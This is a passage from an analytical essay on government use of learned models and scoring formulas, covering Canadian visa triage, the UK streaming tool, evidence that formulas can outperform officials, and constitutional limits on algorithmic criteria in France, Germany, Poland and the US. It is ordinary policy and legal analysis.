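The assessment also says that officers do not know how the model has graded a file. Tao replies that an officer who has to assess eligibility can work out that the file is probably not in the first tier. For example, if 30 of every 100 files are in the first tier, officers assess eligibility for the other 70 and for 3 blind checks, so an officer who assumes that a file is not in the first tier will be right 70 times out of 73. IRCC trains officers not to treat a file's absence from the first tier as a reason to refuse it, and says they still approve most of the files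 they review. Neither the training nor the approval rate shows whether this knowledge makes officers a little more suspicious.

### What the Federal Court has decided

Refused applicants have complained about software in court several times, but the best-known cases concern a different tool, Chinook, an Excel-based program that shows officers many applications on one screen and offers standard wording for refusals. Chinook has no learned criteria.

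In *Haghshenas* (2023), Canada's Federal Court held that the use of artificial intelligence was "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision, according to a summary by CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers. In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), a baking student from Hong Kong argued that an algorithm had refused him. The judge found no evidence of this and added that help from an algorithm would not by itself make the procedure unfair.

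The Iranian student's case, the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), went a little further. The judge rejected her arguments about Chinook, but she won because the officer's reasons did not fit her evidence. The judge also doubted whether IRCC should delete everything its processing software generates each day, since a future case might depend on those records. He was thinking especially of "risk indicators", which can come from a learned tool that looks for patterns in past fraud cases. That tool's results go first to a separate unit, which decides whether to investigate. The student's file contained no risk indicators.

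These rulings make sense, since a bad refusal is bad whether or not software helped, but they leave the learned triage almost untested. The model can only approve applications, and nobody sues over an approval. Applicants in the third tier receive an officer's reasons, which need not mention the sorting. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, sees the remaining difficulty as one of proof, because applicants must show that a system affected the outcome, but the government holds the information they would need.

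### The UK visa streaming tool

For several years the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used software to grade visa applications red, yellow or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They alleged that people of certain nationalities automatically got a red grade, and that officials then spent longer on their applications, treated them with more scepticism and refused more of them. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), written by the claimants' barristers, a high level of refusals then served to justify keeping a nationality on the "suspect" list.

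An invented example shows why such a loop is hard to escape. Countries A and B each send 10,000 applicants a year, and 1,000 from each fail the legal test. The office grades a nationality red if its refusal rate the previous year was above 12%. One year, A's rate reaches 13% because of a single forgery ring, which the police then break up. The next year, officials examine A's applicants closely and B's as usual.

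| | Country A (red) | Country B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, and failed the test | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Refused, but met the test | 1,080 of 9,000 | 360 of 9,000 |
| Refusal rate | 19.8% | 9.6% |

A stays red every year after that, although its applicants are no worse than B's. The office's statistics appear to confirm the grade because officials refuse red applicants at twice the rate.

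The loop does not depend on prejudice. Suppose closer scrutiny makes officials better at finding people who fail the test, but no likelier to refuse the others. They would then refuse 900 unqualified and 360 qualified applicants from A, or 12.6% of the total, which is still above the threshold. Country B has just as many unqualified applicants, but officials miss 400 of them. To find out that the two countries have equal numbers, the office would have to examine a random sample from each equally closely.

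No court ruled on the allegations. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign, and it did so on 7 August. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the Home Office admitted it had a list of countries it considered more likely to pose a risk but would not name them. The loop the claimants alleged could arise without a learned model, since an official who updates a list by hand from last year's refusals would also create it.

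Canada's system could develop a milder version of this feedback loop. If officers refuse more second- and third-tier applicants because of the tier itself, and IRCC later refits the model to those refusals, the model will partly learn from the effects of its own sorting. IRCC updated the China and India models in 2022. The daily blind checks would supply clean data on first-tier files, but detecting the effect would require similar checks on the other tiers, with officers unable to guess the tier.

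### Recommending enforcement cases in the UK

The Home Office also has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends to enforcement staff which case to take up or what to do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained manuals and assessments for the tool through freedom of information requests. It reported in 2024 that an official can accept a recommendation with a click but has to explain a rejection in writing.

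The Home Office describes the tool as a rules-based workflow system and says that a caseworker reviews each recommendation on its merits. By that description it is hand-coded, so it is not evidence about learned criteria. It does show how the design of an override can push officials towards agreement. If an official honestly disagrees with six recommendations in a day and needs five minutes to justify each rejection, they spend half an hour on work that a colleague who accepts everything avoids.

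The Home Office could reasonably want officials to give reasons when they reject a recommendation, because this helps managers find faults in the tool and stops officials from ignoring it on a whim. But when only disagreement takes effort, a low rejection rate cannot show that the recommendations are good. Anyone who later trained a model on those responses would count hurried clicks as considered judgments. Canada's blind checks are a better source of training data because officers reach their own decisions before anyone compares them with the model's.

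## Are learned models more accurate and consistent than rules and officials?

A model trained on officers' past decisions, like Canada's, might seem unable to do better than the officers it copies. Supporters of learned models think that it can, and that models fitted to real outcomes can do better still. Their argument has four premises:

1. Officials decide like cases differently, so a result depends partly on who opens the file.
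2. Statistical formulas usually predict as well as experts, or better.
3. Treating like cases alike is a form of fairness, and a formula always does it.
4. The gains survive in real offices, with ordinary staff and untidy data.

If all four hold, agencies have good reason to replace officials' discretion, and perhaps some written rules, with learned models.

### How much officials differ

The best evidence on how consistently officials decide comes from American disability benefits. If the Social Security Administration refuses someone benefits, they can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides whether their impairment rules out substantial work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed about 3.3 million of these decisions from 2007 to 2015. According to its report *Social Security Disability* (2017), a strict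 judge (at the 5th percentile) would allow a typical claim 42% of the time, and a lenient judge (at the 95th) 88%. The other tenth of judges fell outside this range.

GAO did not ask which judges were right, but the gap between them sets a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose each claim has one correct answer and 65 of every 100 typical claims deserve benefits. The strict judge then wrongly refuses at least 23 people, and the lenient judge wrongly pays at least 23. If the correct share were different, the two numbers would change, but they would still total at least 46.

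Differences in the severity of impairments cannot explain much of this gap. The agency generally assigns cases to judges at random, so lenient judges receive roughly the same mixture of mild and severe impairments as strict ones. Random assignment matters here because the agency's data do not record severity, and defenders of discretion often say that missing facts of this kind explain why officials differ.

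Agency officials told GAO that the variation was unsurprising, since independent judges decide hard appeals. The gap narrowed from 50 percentage points in 2007 to 45 in 2015. Officials credited closer monitoring and reviews of a random sample of allowed claims, so an agency can reduce variation somewhat without a model. Judges' raw approval rates still ranged from 8.6% to 98.2% in the year to July 2026, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*.

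Asylum decisions show larger differences between judges, but they are weaker evidence of inconsistency. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) estimates that the same representative applicant's chance of success would vary by 57 percentage points between immigration judges if the person first applied in court, and by 47 points if the person had applied to the government beforehand. GAO could not control for the merits of each claim. TRAC (2025), a research project that collects immigration court records, reported that individual judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%. Part of that range reflects the cases each judge receives, because nationality, detention and legal representation all affect results.

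Facts missing from the record matter more when one official seems to contradict himself. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When they matched cases that looked alike in the court's records, the paired cases had the same result 76% of the time before the same magistrate and about 55% of the time before different magistrates. The 55% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the matched pairs do not seem to represent the whole caseload. Magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates refusing it at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time.

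Manchanda and colleagues then looked for decisions that no short decision tree fitted to the magistrate's own record could reproduce. These made up about 18% of the total, and the researchers read the hearing forms for 100 of them. Every one was explained by a mistake on the form, a charge in another county, or a detail that the magistrate knew and the database lacked. For example, a magistrate released one man accused of assaulting a relative but required money bail from another, because the second assault was much more violent. The database gave both assaults the same code. The forms cannot show whether the stated reasons drove the decisions, but a model trained on this database would have treated the two men alike.

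### Formulas against experts

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on such comparisons, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' informal judgment with a statistical method, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust made the same case in 1989 with evidence from many more studies.

Bail is the best-studied modern example, partly because bail law calls for a prediction of what a defendant will do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) trained a model on past defendants and compared it with judges. Courts see only how released defendants behave, which is called the selective-labels problem. The study got around much of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed, so their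 caseloads show how such people behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the study had to try a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" used simulations to estimate that following a model's risk predictions in bail decisions could have cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. Stricter judges were not better at spotting risk, since the extra people they jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. Even a model trained only to predict the judges' own decisions did better than the judges, apparently because it kept their usual pattern and left out their reactions to irrelevant details. An imitation model can therefore improve on the officials it learned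 from if their errors are mostly scattered, but it will still repeat the errors they share.

Later work on judges is less favourable to models. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the field and found that comparisons of judges with models gave mixed results. Using the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting the model make only the decisions those judges get wrong brought clear gains, but whether it should make every decision depended on how one weighs jailing defendants against misconduct by those released. Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges with an algorithm and found that some judges beat it. The better judges made good use of case details that the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges had the same files but gave weight to facts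 that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

In a randomised trial of a widely used American bail score, judges saw the score in half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses the trial and finds that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have led to worse classification. Using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. This does not contradict the earlier simulations, because the trial tested a ready-made score with nine factors, while Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a much more flexible model to local cases.

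Two experiments in Senegal suggest when a model will outperform officials or simpler rules. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports an experiment in Dakar that randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to one of two ways of setting a property's taxable value. In half, officials used their judgment on the spot. In the rest, an algorithm fitted to 4,916 professional valuations set the value from satellite images and characteristics that officials recorded. The researchers also calculated the values that a simpler formula would have given using only location and built area. Certified assessors valued 2,289 properties as a benchmark.

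| Method | Reduction in valuation error, compared with officials | Effective tax rate on the most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | | 1.7% |
| Algorithm using officials' records | 45% | 5.2% |
| Location and built area only | 56% | 6.6% |
| Tax code, applied to benchmark values | | 8.6% |

Officials undervalued expensive properties so much that their owners paid a lower rate than the owners of the cheapest fifth, who paid 3.8%. Corruption does not seem to be the reason, because officials made the same error when they valued properties from photographs and had nothing to gain. They still had an advantage on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials if the government most wants to avoid overcharging poor owners.

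In the second experiment, inspectors chose half of Senegal's annual tax audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring formula chose the rest (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). The formula's audits uncovered 47% less evasion than the inspectors' audits. The formula was not a learned model, but the researchers calculated that machine learning would have raised the amount detected only moderately.

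In Dakar, the law taxes market rental value, which professionals could measure and which a few recorded facts about a building predict well. In the audits, no one could measure evasion beforehand, and inspectors knew things about firms that the data did not contain. Most welfare and visa decisions probably resemble the audits more closely. The Dakar formula also made an entitlement decision and not just a selection, which is rare among these systems.

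### Short formulas as rivals to complex models

In Dakar, the formula with two inputs beat the algorithm with many, even though the formula had fitted the professional valuations less well. The algorithm relied on property characteristics, some of which officials had entered wrongly. A model with more variables depends on more data being recorded correctly.

There is more evidence from courts that complex models add little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas. Researchers often grade these tools by the chance that they rate a random person who went on to offend or miss court as riskier than a random person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Six pretrial tools, most of which simply add up points, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Complex models gain most from images, sound and text, but a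 bail file can usually be reduced to a few facts, such as age and criminal record.

A short formula can be equivalent to an ordinary written rule. Under the invented two-variable model from the first section, people who receive the top-up and have a recent change in self-employment score 0.38. Those with only one of these features score 0.21 or 0.20, and those with neither score 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, the model selects the same people as the rule "check everyone who receives the top-up and has changed self-employment in the last 24 months". With 17 variables the match would be looser, but an agency could still round the weights to whole points and publish the scale. The procedure would have found the criteria, and a minister or legislature could then debate them.

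This weakens the case for learned models more than it strengthens the case for officials. Data can show which criteria predict an error and how much each matters, and an agency can write those findings into rules instead of leaving them inside a model. Kleinberg and colleagues' more flexible model is some evidence that complexity can improve accuracy, so an agency should measure how much accuracy the simpler version loses before choosing.

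### Consistency as fairness

Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace judges, but they make the case that formulas are more consistent. A formula gives identical cases the same score, whereas two judges may decide them differently. Researchers can also test a formula for bias on thousands of files, which they cannot do with a person, and a formula is easier to correct than a judge. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein, Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai have defended government algorithms on similar grounds.

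In Dakar, which official valued a property explained 34% of the variation in valuation error. Officials also valued the same photographed property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired, although retired owners there did not have cheaper properties or lower incomes. Being assessed by a different official does not justify charging one owner more tax than a neighbour. Taxpayers in the study were at first indifferent between valuation by officials and by the algorithm, but slightly preferred the algorithm after learning that it taxed people more equally.

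But a written rule, such as the monthly income threshold in Marta's case, is just as consistent. Consistency is therefore a reason to prefer either kind of rule to discretion, but it gives learned models no advantage over written rules. A learned model may be less stable, because its answers can change whenever the agency refits it. Many different models can also fit the same data about equally well. For one Harris County magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues found 1,188 decision trees that did. An agency that picks one applies the same criteria to everybody, but a person near the line might have had a different result under another.

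Whether two cases count as alike depends on the facts in the file. Robodebt treated Daniel and Priya consistently when it charged each of them A$3,250, because their tax records were identical, but only Priya owed the money.

Consistency can also concentrate errors in one group. Suppose that officials wrongly decide 800 of 10,000 claims, with the errors spread evenly, and that a model gets only 500 wrong. If 400 of the model's errors affect the 1,000 freelancers among the claimants, the error rate for freelancers rises from 8% to 40%, while everyone else's falls from 8% to about 1%. The model is still more accurate and more consistent overall, but a freelancer who compares decisions with colleagues will find that they all got the same answer and may conclude that it is right.

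Officials can agree more often for reasons unrelated to good judgment. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges refused 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. Two judges who each refused 94% of applicants at random would agree 89% of the time, compared with 50% if each refused half. Of the 130 judges who had decided cases every year since 2021, three-quarters now refused a larger share, with an average rise of 33 percentage points. A model trained on the decisions of 2021 would have stayed consistent, but it would be hard to tell whether it was applying the law or just the habits of that year's judges.

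### Gains in working offices

The Dutch tax administration provides the clearest example of a gain in routine work. Businesses can claim back value-added tax (VAT) they have paid, and the administration built a model to choose which refund claims its inspectors should check. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) found that the share of checked returns with errors rose from 17% to 34%, which brought in about €60 million a year in extra tax.

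The auditors called this model relatively simple. The administration's model for personal income tax did less well because it did not identify the likely error, so inspectors still had to review the whole return. Staff have time to check about 350,000 of the roughly one million potential errors found each year, so a score that comes with the location of the likely error saves them a lot of work.

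Even this success depends on what one counts, because both models picked only returns that seemed to declare too little tax, and the administration did not look for people who had paid too much. This went against its own policy, and the responsible minister promised to change the models. The figures also compare the new method only with the old one, so they do not show how much of the gain would have come from a short rule, such as checking the largest refunds first. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model's referrals were about as well-founded as caseworkers', so one cannot assume that every model will double the yield.

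Gains from learned models tend to shrink when an official decides whether to act on the model's output. In the randomised bail trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time, but defendants' later behaviour did not differ significantly between the trial groups. In Virginia, judges who received risk scores at sentencing were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that effects in real institutions are often smaller than tests of a model alone suggest. In Senegal, tax staff were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the formula had chosen it. The Dutch VAT model and the Dakar formula largely avoided this problem, because the VAT model only decided which files inspectors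 received and the Dakar formula set the value itself.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

An agency could test all this directly by drawing cases at random from all applicants rather than from flagged cases. Officials would decide the cases in the usual way, and the agency would separately apply a learned model and a short written rule to the same files. Specialists would then investigate every case fully, with interviews, payslips or medical examinations, and apply the legal test without knowing the other decisions. Several officials should decide some of the same cases, to measure how much officials vary, and a second set of specialists should repeat some of the investigations.

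The sample needs to be large. With 2,000 cases and an error rate of 10%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. A group that makes up 5% of applicants would have only 100 cases in the sample, and its margin would be about 6 points. The agency would have to draw extra cases from small groups to learn whether a model performed poorly for them.

The Dakar study comes close to this design. It used random assignment, included a simple formula, and measured results against the value that the law taxes. However, officials and the algorithm valued different neighbourhoods, and only one assessor valued each benchmark property, so the study can't show how often two assessors would have agreed. The algorithms were also trained on assessors' valuations, which may have given them an advantage. When the researchers refitted the algorithms to values from their own surveys,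 the algorithms predicted less well but still did better than the officials.

France's Caf already does the most expensive part of such a test when it checks a random sample of files each year. Before the next round, it could record which files in the sample its model, a two-line rule and an experienced inspector would each choose to check.

Some legal tests would be hard to evaluate this way. If two sets of specialists agreed on only 80 of 100 disability claims, an agency could not tell whether a model that disagreed with one set on 15 of them was making mistakes until it settled what the test means. If officers, the model and the rule would all refuse certain visitor visa applicants, the government could find out whether those refusals were right only by letting some of the applicants in.

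## Who has the authority to make the criteria

Even if a learned model beat both the officials and the short written rule in the comparison just described, some lawyers would still object to an agency using it. They argue that public power has to follow criteria that an authorised body set and announced in advance. A learned model's criteria come from its data and developers, so in their view an agency that uses them to make decisions acts without authority, however accurate the model is.

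Better accuracy does not answer this objection. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) points to social media platforms, which let far more people publish and organise but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should make the rules. Abiri asks whether people accept a power as rightful, which is different from whether it is lawful. The highest Dutch administrative court approved the all-or-nothing reading for years, and the resulting scandal still brought down a government.

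### What ordinary administration already allows

Taken literally, the demand for criteria announced in advance would rule out many decisions by officials as well as learned models. An official deciding whether Marta "lacks the means to meet reasonable needs" must also decide, with no announced rule on the point, whether her €2,000 from January must last until April. Courts accept such decisions because the legislature gave the judgment to an official, who must read the file, give reasons and answer to a court. The demand is more defensible if it is only that criteria come from either an enacted text or an official whom the law entrusted with the decision. Critics then have to show that a model's criteria come from neither.

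The objection also fits entitlement decisions better than selection decisions, because legislatures have rarely enacted criteria for choosing whom to check. They can instead authorise an automated system and set conditions on its use, as Germany did in Section 88 of its Fiscal Code, which lets tax offices use automated risk management. The system must send enough randomly chosen cases to officials, officials must examine the cases it flags and be able to pick others, and the offices must regularly review how well it works. The section also forbids publishing details of the system if that would endanger the equal and lawful collection of tax, so the selection criteria can stay secret.

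### France: algorithms that revise their own rules

On 12 June 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which can review a bill before it becomes law, ruled on a data protection bill in decision 2018-765 DC. The bill allowed agencies to decide individual cases solely by algorithm. The senators who challenged it argued that an agency using self-learning algorithms would not know which rules it had applied, that the government would be handing its rule-making power to software, and that nobody could publish rules that could not be determined in advance.

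The Council struck out some wording elsewhere in the bill but upheld the provision on algorithms, reasoning that it let an agency assess a person's situation by algorithm only under rules and criteria the agency had defined beforehand. An agency could not use an algorithm to act without a legal basis or to apply anything other than the law in force. The Council also listed conditions:

- The decision must state that the agency used an algorithm, and the person can ask for its main characteristics. If the agency has to keep the working principles secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
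- The person can appeal within the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. A court can demand its characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

Finally, the agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, clearly and in detail, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

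The Council's rule against self-revising algorithms is narrower than a ban on learned models. A model that refits itself every night with nobody approving the new version would violate it. A regression like Caf's keeps the same weights for years, and staff validate them, so it could count as criteria defined in advance. But Caf could not use it to impose a debt. The law bases a debt on what a household received and was entitled to, not on its resemblance to households that Caf overpaid, and the Council allowed algorithms to apply only the law in force. For entitlement decisions, the requirement to apply existing law is a more serious obstacle to learned criteria than the better-known rule against self-revision.

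The Council returned to the subject in 2020, when a students' union challenged the rules that let universities keep their admissions algorithms confidential. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) gives the background. The Council upheld the rules but held that each university must publish, once the admissions round is over, the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. It did not require full advance notice in this case. Applicants could see each course's general expectations beforehand, but they learned the detailed criteria too late to act on them.

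### Germany: no discretion without an official

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An authority has a margin of appreciation when the law gives it the final say on whether the facts meet a legal test, as when it grades an examination.

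Marta's monthly €1,200 rule could qualify, but a decision on whether to waive an overpayment could not. The "reasonable needs" test is less clear. German courts normally treat a vague legal term as having one correct application, which they review in full, so the wording of section 35a does not exclude every vague standard. In practice, the section leaves little use for learned models in fully automated decisions, because programmers can code the rule where the law settles the outcome. A model might still help establish a fact, for example by reading a payslip.

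The limit has two large gaps. Tax and social security have their own procedural codes, which do not mention discretion and allow full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Section 35a also does not apply when an official signs a model's recommendation. EU law has partly closed the second gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, that producing a score is an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A government agency whose staff nearly always follow a score may therefore need a law that authorises the scoring and protects the people scored.

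Earlier that year, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software that searches across databases. It held that parliament itself must set the main limits on data and methods, though published administrative rules may fill in details. It also warned that self-learning systems could move away from their original human programming. The case concerned policing, but no German court has come closer to addressing who makes learned criteria.

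German politicians now want to loosen section 35a. Bund und Länder's *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), an agreement between the chancellor and the heads of the state governments, commits them to amending the procedure acts by the end of 2027 to make AI easier to use. AI use would be lawful unless a statute forbids it, which reverses the present default. The agreement names section 35a but does not specify whether the exclusion of discretionary decisions would remain.

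The section has not changed yet. The reform that parliament passed in May 2026, set out in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), dealt with matters such as email, evidence and time limits. According to Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), the government aimed to put a further bill on the procedure act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026.

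Other bills concern how agencies build models. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Sechsten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze*, a social security bill, responds to a concern that the law does not yet regulate AI model development with enough certainty. A 2026 draft for migration offices would let them train models on personal data, but staff would still decide each case.

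### Poland: criteria in the wrong kind of law

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Those in the third had access to only a narrow set of programmes. A computer assigned the profile from the answers to 24 questions. Parliament had left the details to a ministerial regulation, and the Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal.

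On 6 June 2018, in case K 53/16, the Tribunal ruled that the criteria for profiling belonged in a statute. The Polish constitution requires a statute to set the principles and procedures by which authorities collect information about people, so parliament could not leave the criteria to a minister. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019.

Ministry staff had written the questions and the points by hand, so the Tribunal did not rule on learned criteria. It also did not object to scoring people. But if a minister's regulation was too low a form of law to set the criteria, weights that a data team fits and never publishes should have even less authority. On the other hand, parliament might be able to satisfy the ruling with a statute that lists the permitted data and the purpose of the score but leaves the weights to a model.

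### Code as rulemaking

A US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers make rules without any of these steps whenever they alter a policy while translating it into software. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Each applied to every claimant in the same situation, but none went through public comment.

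Agencies can reply that they could never consult the public on every line of code, and American law does not require consultation on rules that merely interpret existing ones. Citron answered that code binds staff far more tightly than an interpretation does, because a caseworker can depart from a manual but not from a program that offers no other option. Citron proposed that agencies publish and test their source code, let the public comment through review boards, and automate only policies that had gone through rulemaking.

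In 2016 Arkansas began using a scoring system, instead of a nurse's judgment, to set how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2018 a judge barred the system because the state had not properly put the change out for public comment, a ruling that did not depend on whether the scores were good.

The problem returns every time an agency refits a learned model. Abiri cites Ryan Calo and Citron's later work for the concern that agencies come to make rules by updating models instead of consulting the public. When the Dutch benefits office refitted its childcare model, a parent's chance of being checked could change even though no minister or member of parliament had changed anything. Abiri suggests reserving full public rulemaking for systems that significantly affect legal outcomes or access to services, with publication and registration for the rest. By that test, the order in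 which clerks open files would not need full rulemaking, but the bank-date question in Marta's top-up might well need it, since it was worth €400 to her and perhaps much more across all claimants.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a different argument against learned criteria in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and use the prediction to make decisions about that person. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential systems, including the COMPAS score used in American criminal courts. They tested the developers' claims of accuracy, efficiency and fairness against a list of objections and found that the objections applied to all eight.

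Several of these objections match cases in welfare and tax. The outcome an agency can measure often differs from the one it cares about, as when Rotterdam recorded honest mistakes as fraud. The people in the training data may differ from those the model later scores, as may have happened in Amsterdam. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a defendant is likely to miss a court date, for example, a text reminder might work better than jail. These problems are hard to fix by redesigning a system, so Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on its developers.

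This is mainly an argument that such systems fail to achieve their own stated aims, so better evidence could in principle answer it. It mostly does not apply to the Dakar property formula, because the formula estimates something that exists now, that assessors can measure and that the law taxes. A fraud model like Caf's falls in between. It is used to find errors already in a file, not to predict future conduct, but it still scores people by their resemblance to others. Even if a model met every objection, the question of who had authorised its criteria would remain.

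### The delegation defence

Under American constitutional law, Congress may let an agency make policy if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that a learning algorithm easily meets this test because it cannot run until a person has stated mathematically what it should optimise. An objective such as "minimise the number of missed large overpayments among 50,000 checks" gives clearer direction than the "public interest" standards that courts have accepted. Coglianese and Lehr see the algorithm as a tool, like a measuring instrument, and argue that the people who set its objective still hold the authority.

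The legal part of this defence has held up. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court kept the intelligible-principle test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a fund for telephone and internet access. It also accepted that a private company could calculate the figures behind a federal charge as long as the agency had the final say. An agency could make the same argument about a contractor that builds its model.

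Coglianese and Lehr show that a human chose the objective, but that person may not be the one the law authorised to choose it. Caf's staff chose its training target partly for statistical and workload reasons, and the IRS's preference for audits that end in a correction became policy without a vote in Congress.

The objective also does not determine the criteria. Rotterdam wanted to find breaches of the rules, and its model raised young people's scores based on very few files, though no one at the city had decided that being young should count. An agency could give an exact objective and still have to choose among many sets of criteria, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. A stronger version of the defence would rest authority on approval by an official with the legal power to make the rule, who would read the fitted criteria, accept or reject them, and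 give reasons. That works for the 17 variables in Caf's model, but much less well for the 315 in Rotterdam's.

### Personal directives

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett build on Kaplow's trade-off, in which a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply. They argue that if prediction and communication become easy, lawmakers will only need to state a broad aim, and machines will turn it into "microdirectives", precise instructions for one person in one situation. Instead of "drive reasonably" or a fixed limit of 60, a driver would see a speed limit based on the weather, the traffic and the driver's own record.

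In Marta's case, the law might state only that freelancers should be able to meet reasonable needs all year round. On 1 February she would learn that she will receive €150 that month, based on a model's prediction of her next client payment and the expectation that she has saved part of January's. This has an advantage over both versions of the top-up because she knows the amount before she spends anything, which the standard never allowed, and her result no longer depends on whether €850 arrived on 31 January or 1 February.

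Marta's directive would meet the demand for advance notice, but only for her. Abiri lists the formal virtues that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller expected of law, including generality, publicity, clarity and relative stability. The directive is clear, but it is not general, and it may change next month. Her neighbour gets a different figure from the same model, and neither can tell whether the difference follows from the law's aim or from a mistake. Parliament could debate the aim, but few members would vote against "reasonable needs". The dispute is over how much a freelancer should save, and the model would set that amount privately for each person. Someone would also have to define what counts as a met need, since no official record contains it. The lawmakers Casey and Niblett describe would still have to make that hard choice when they set the model's training target.

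### Freezing a model and enacting it

An agency could instead fit a model, freeze it, and ask a minister or parliament to adopt it as a written rule, as Australia did with the score that sets older people's home care. The criteria would then have an author with legal authority, a publication date and a date of entry into force. This would go a long way towards meeting the French demand for criteria defined in advance and the Polish demand for a statute. If the agency consulted the public before the rule was adopted, it would also meet Citron's demand for public comment.

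A rule fixed in statute goes out of date. Suppose parliament enacts the check from the two-variable model, covering everyone who receives the top-up and has changed self-employment in the last 24 months. In the first year, 1,000 people meet the test and inspectors find 380 large overpayments. Then clients begin reporting payments directly to the agency, and the number of large overpayments falls to 150. The law still requires all 1,000 checks until parliament amends it, while an agency free to refit the model could send its inspectors elsewhere. But agencies that are free to refit often don't. Caf used its previous model for about six years, and an expiry date in the statute could bring changes sooner than that.

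Enactment also does little if nobody can amend the text. Parliament can strike one line from a points scale and see what remains. Rotterdam's model applied up to 4,500 tests to each file. If members removed age from it, the remaining decision trees would no longer work properly together, and the agency would have to train a new model that the members had not voted on. They could only accept or reject the whole model, on the advice of the people who built it. Abiri calls the danger "legitimacy-washing" and cites a survey experiment in China in which legal form raised people's acceptance of policies as controversial as online censorship. If legal form alone has that effect, public acceptance of an enacted model would be weak evidence that anyone had scrutinised it.

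Enacting an entitlement score also changes what counts as a mistake. When a model only estimates whether a person meets a legal test, she can show that it got her case wrong. Once a statute sets payments by score, the score is the legal test. She can still prove that the office entered a wrong fact, but not that the score misjudged her needs. For example, if the Australian parliament had enacted income averaging for future benefits, Daniel, who earned nothing while on benefit, would have lawfully lost the A$3,250. The advantage would have been that members had to defend that result before it happened to anyone.

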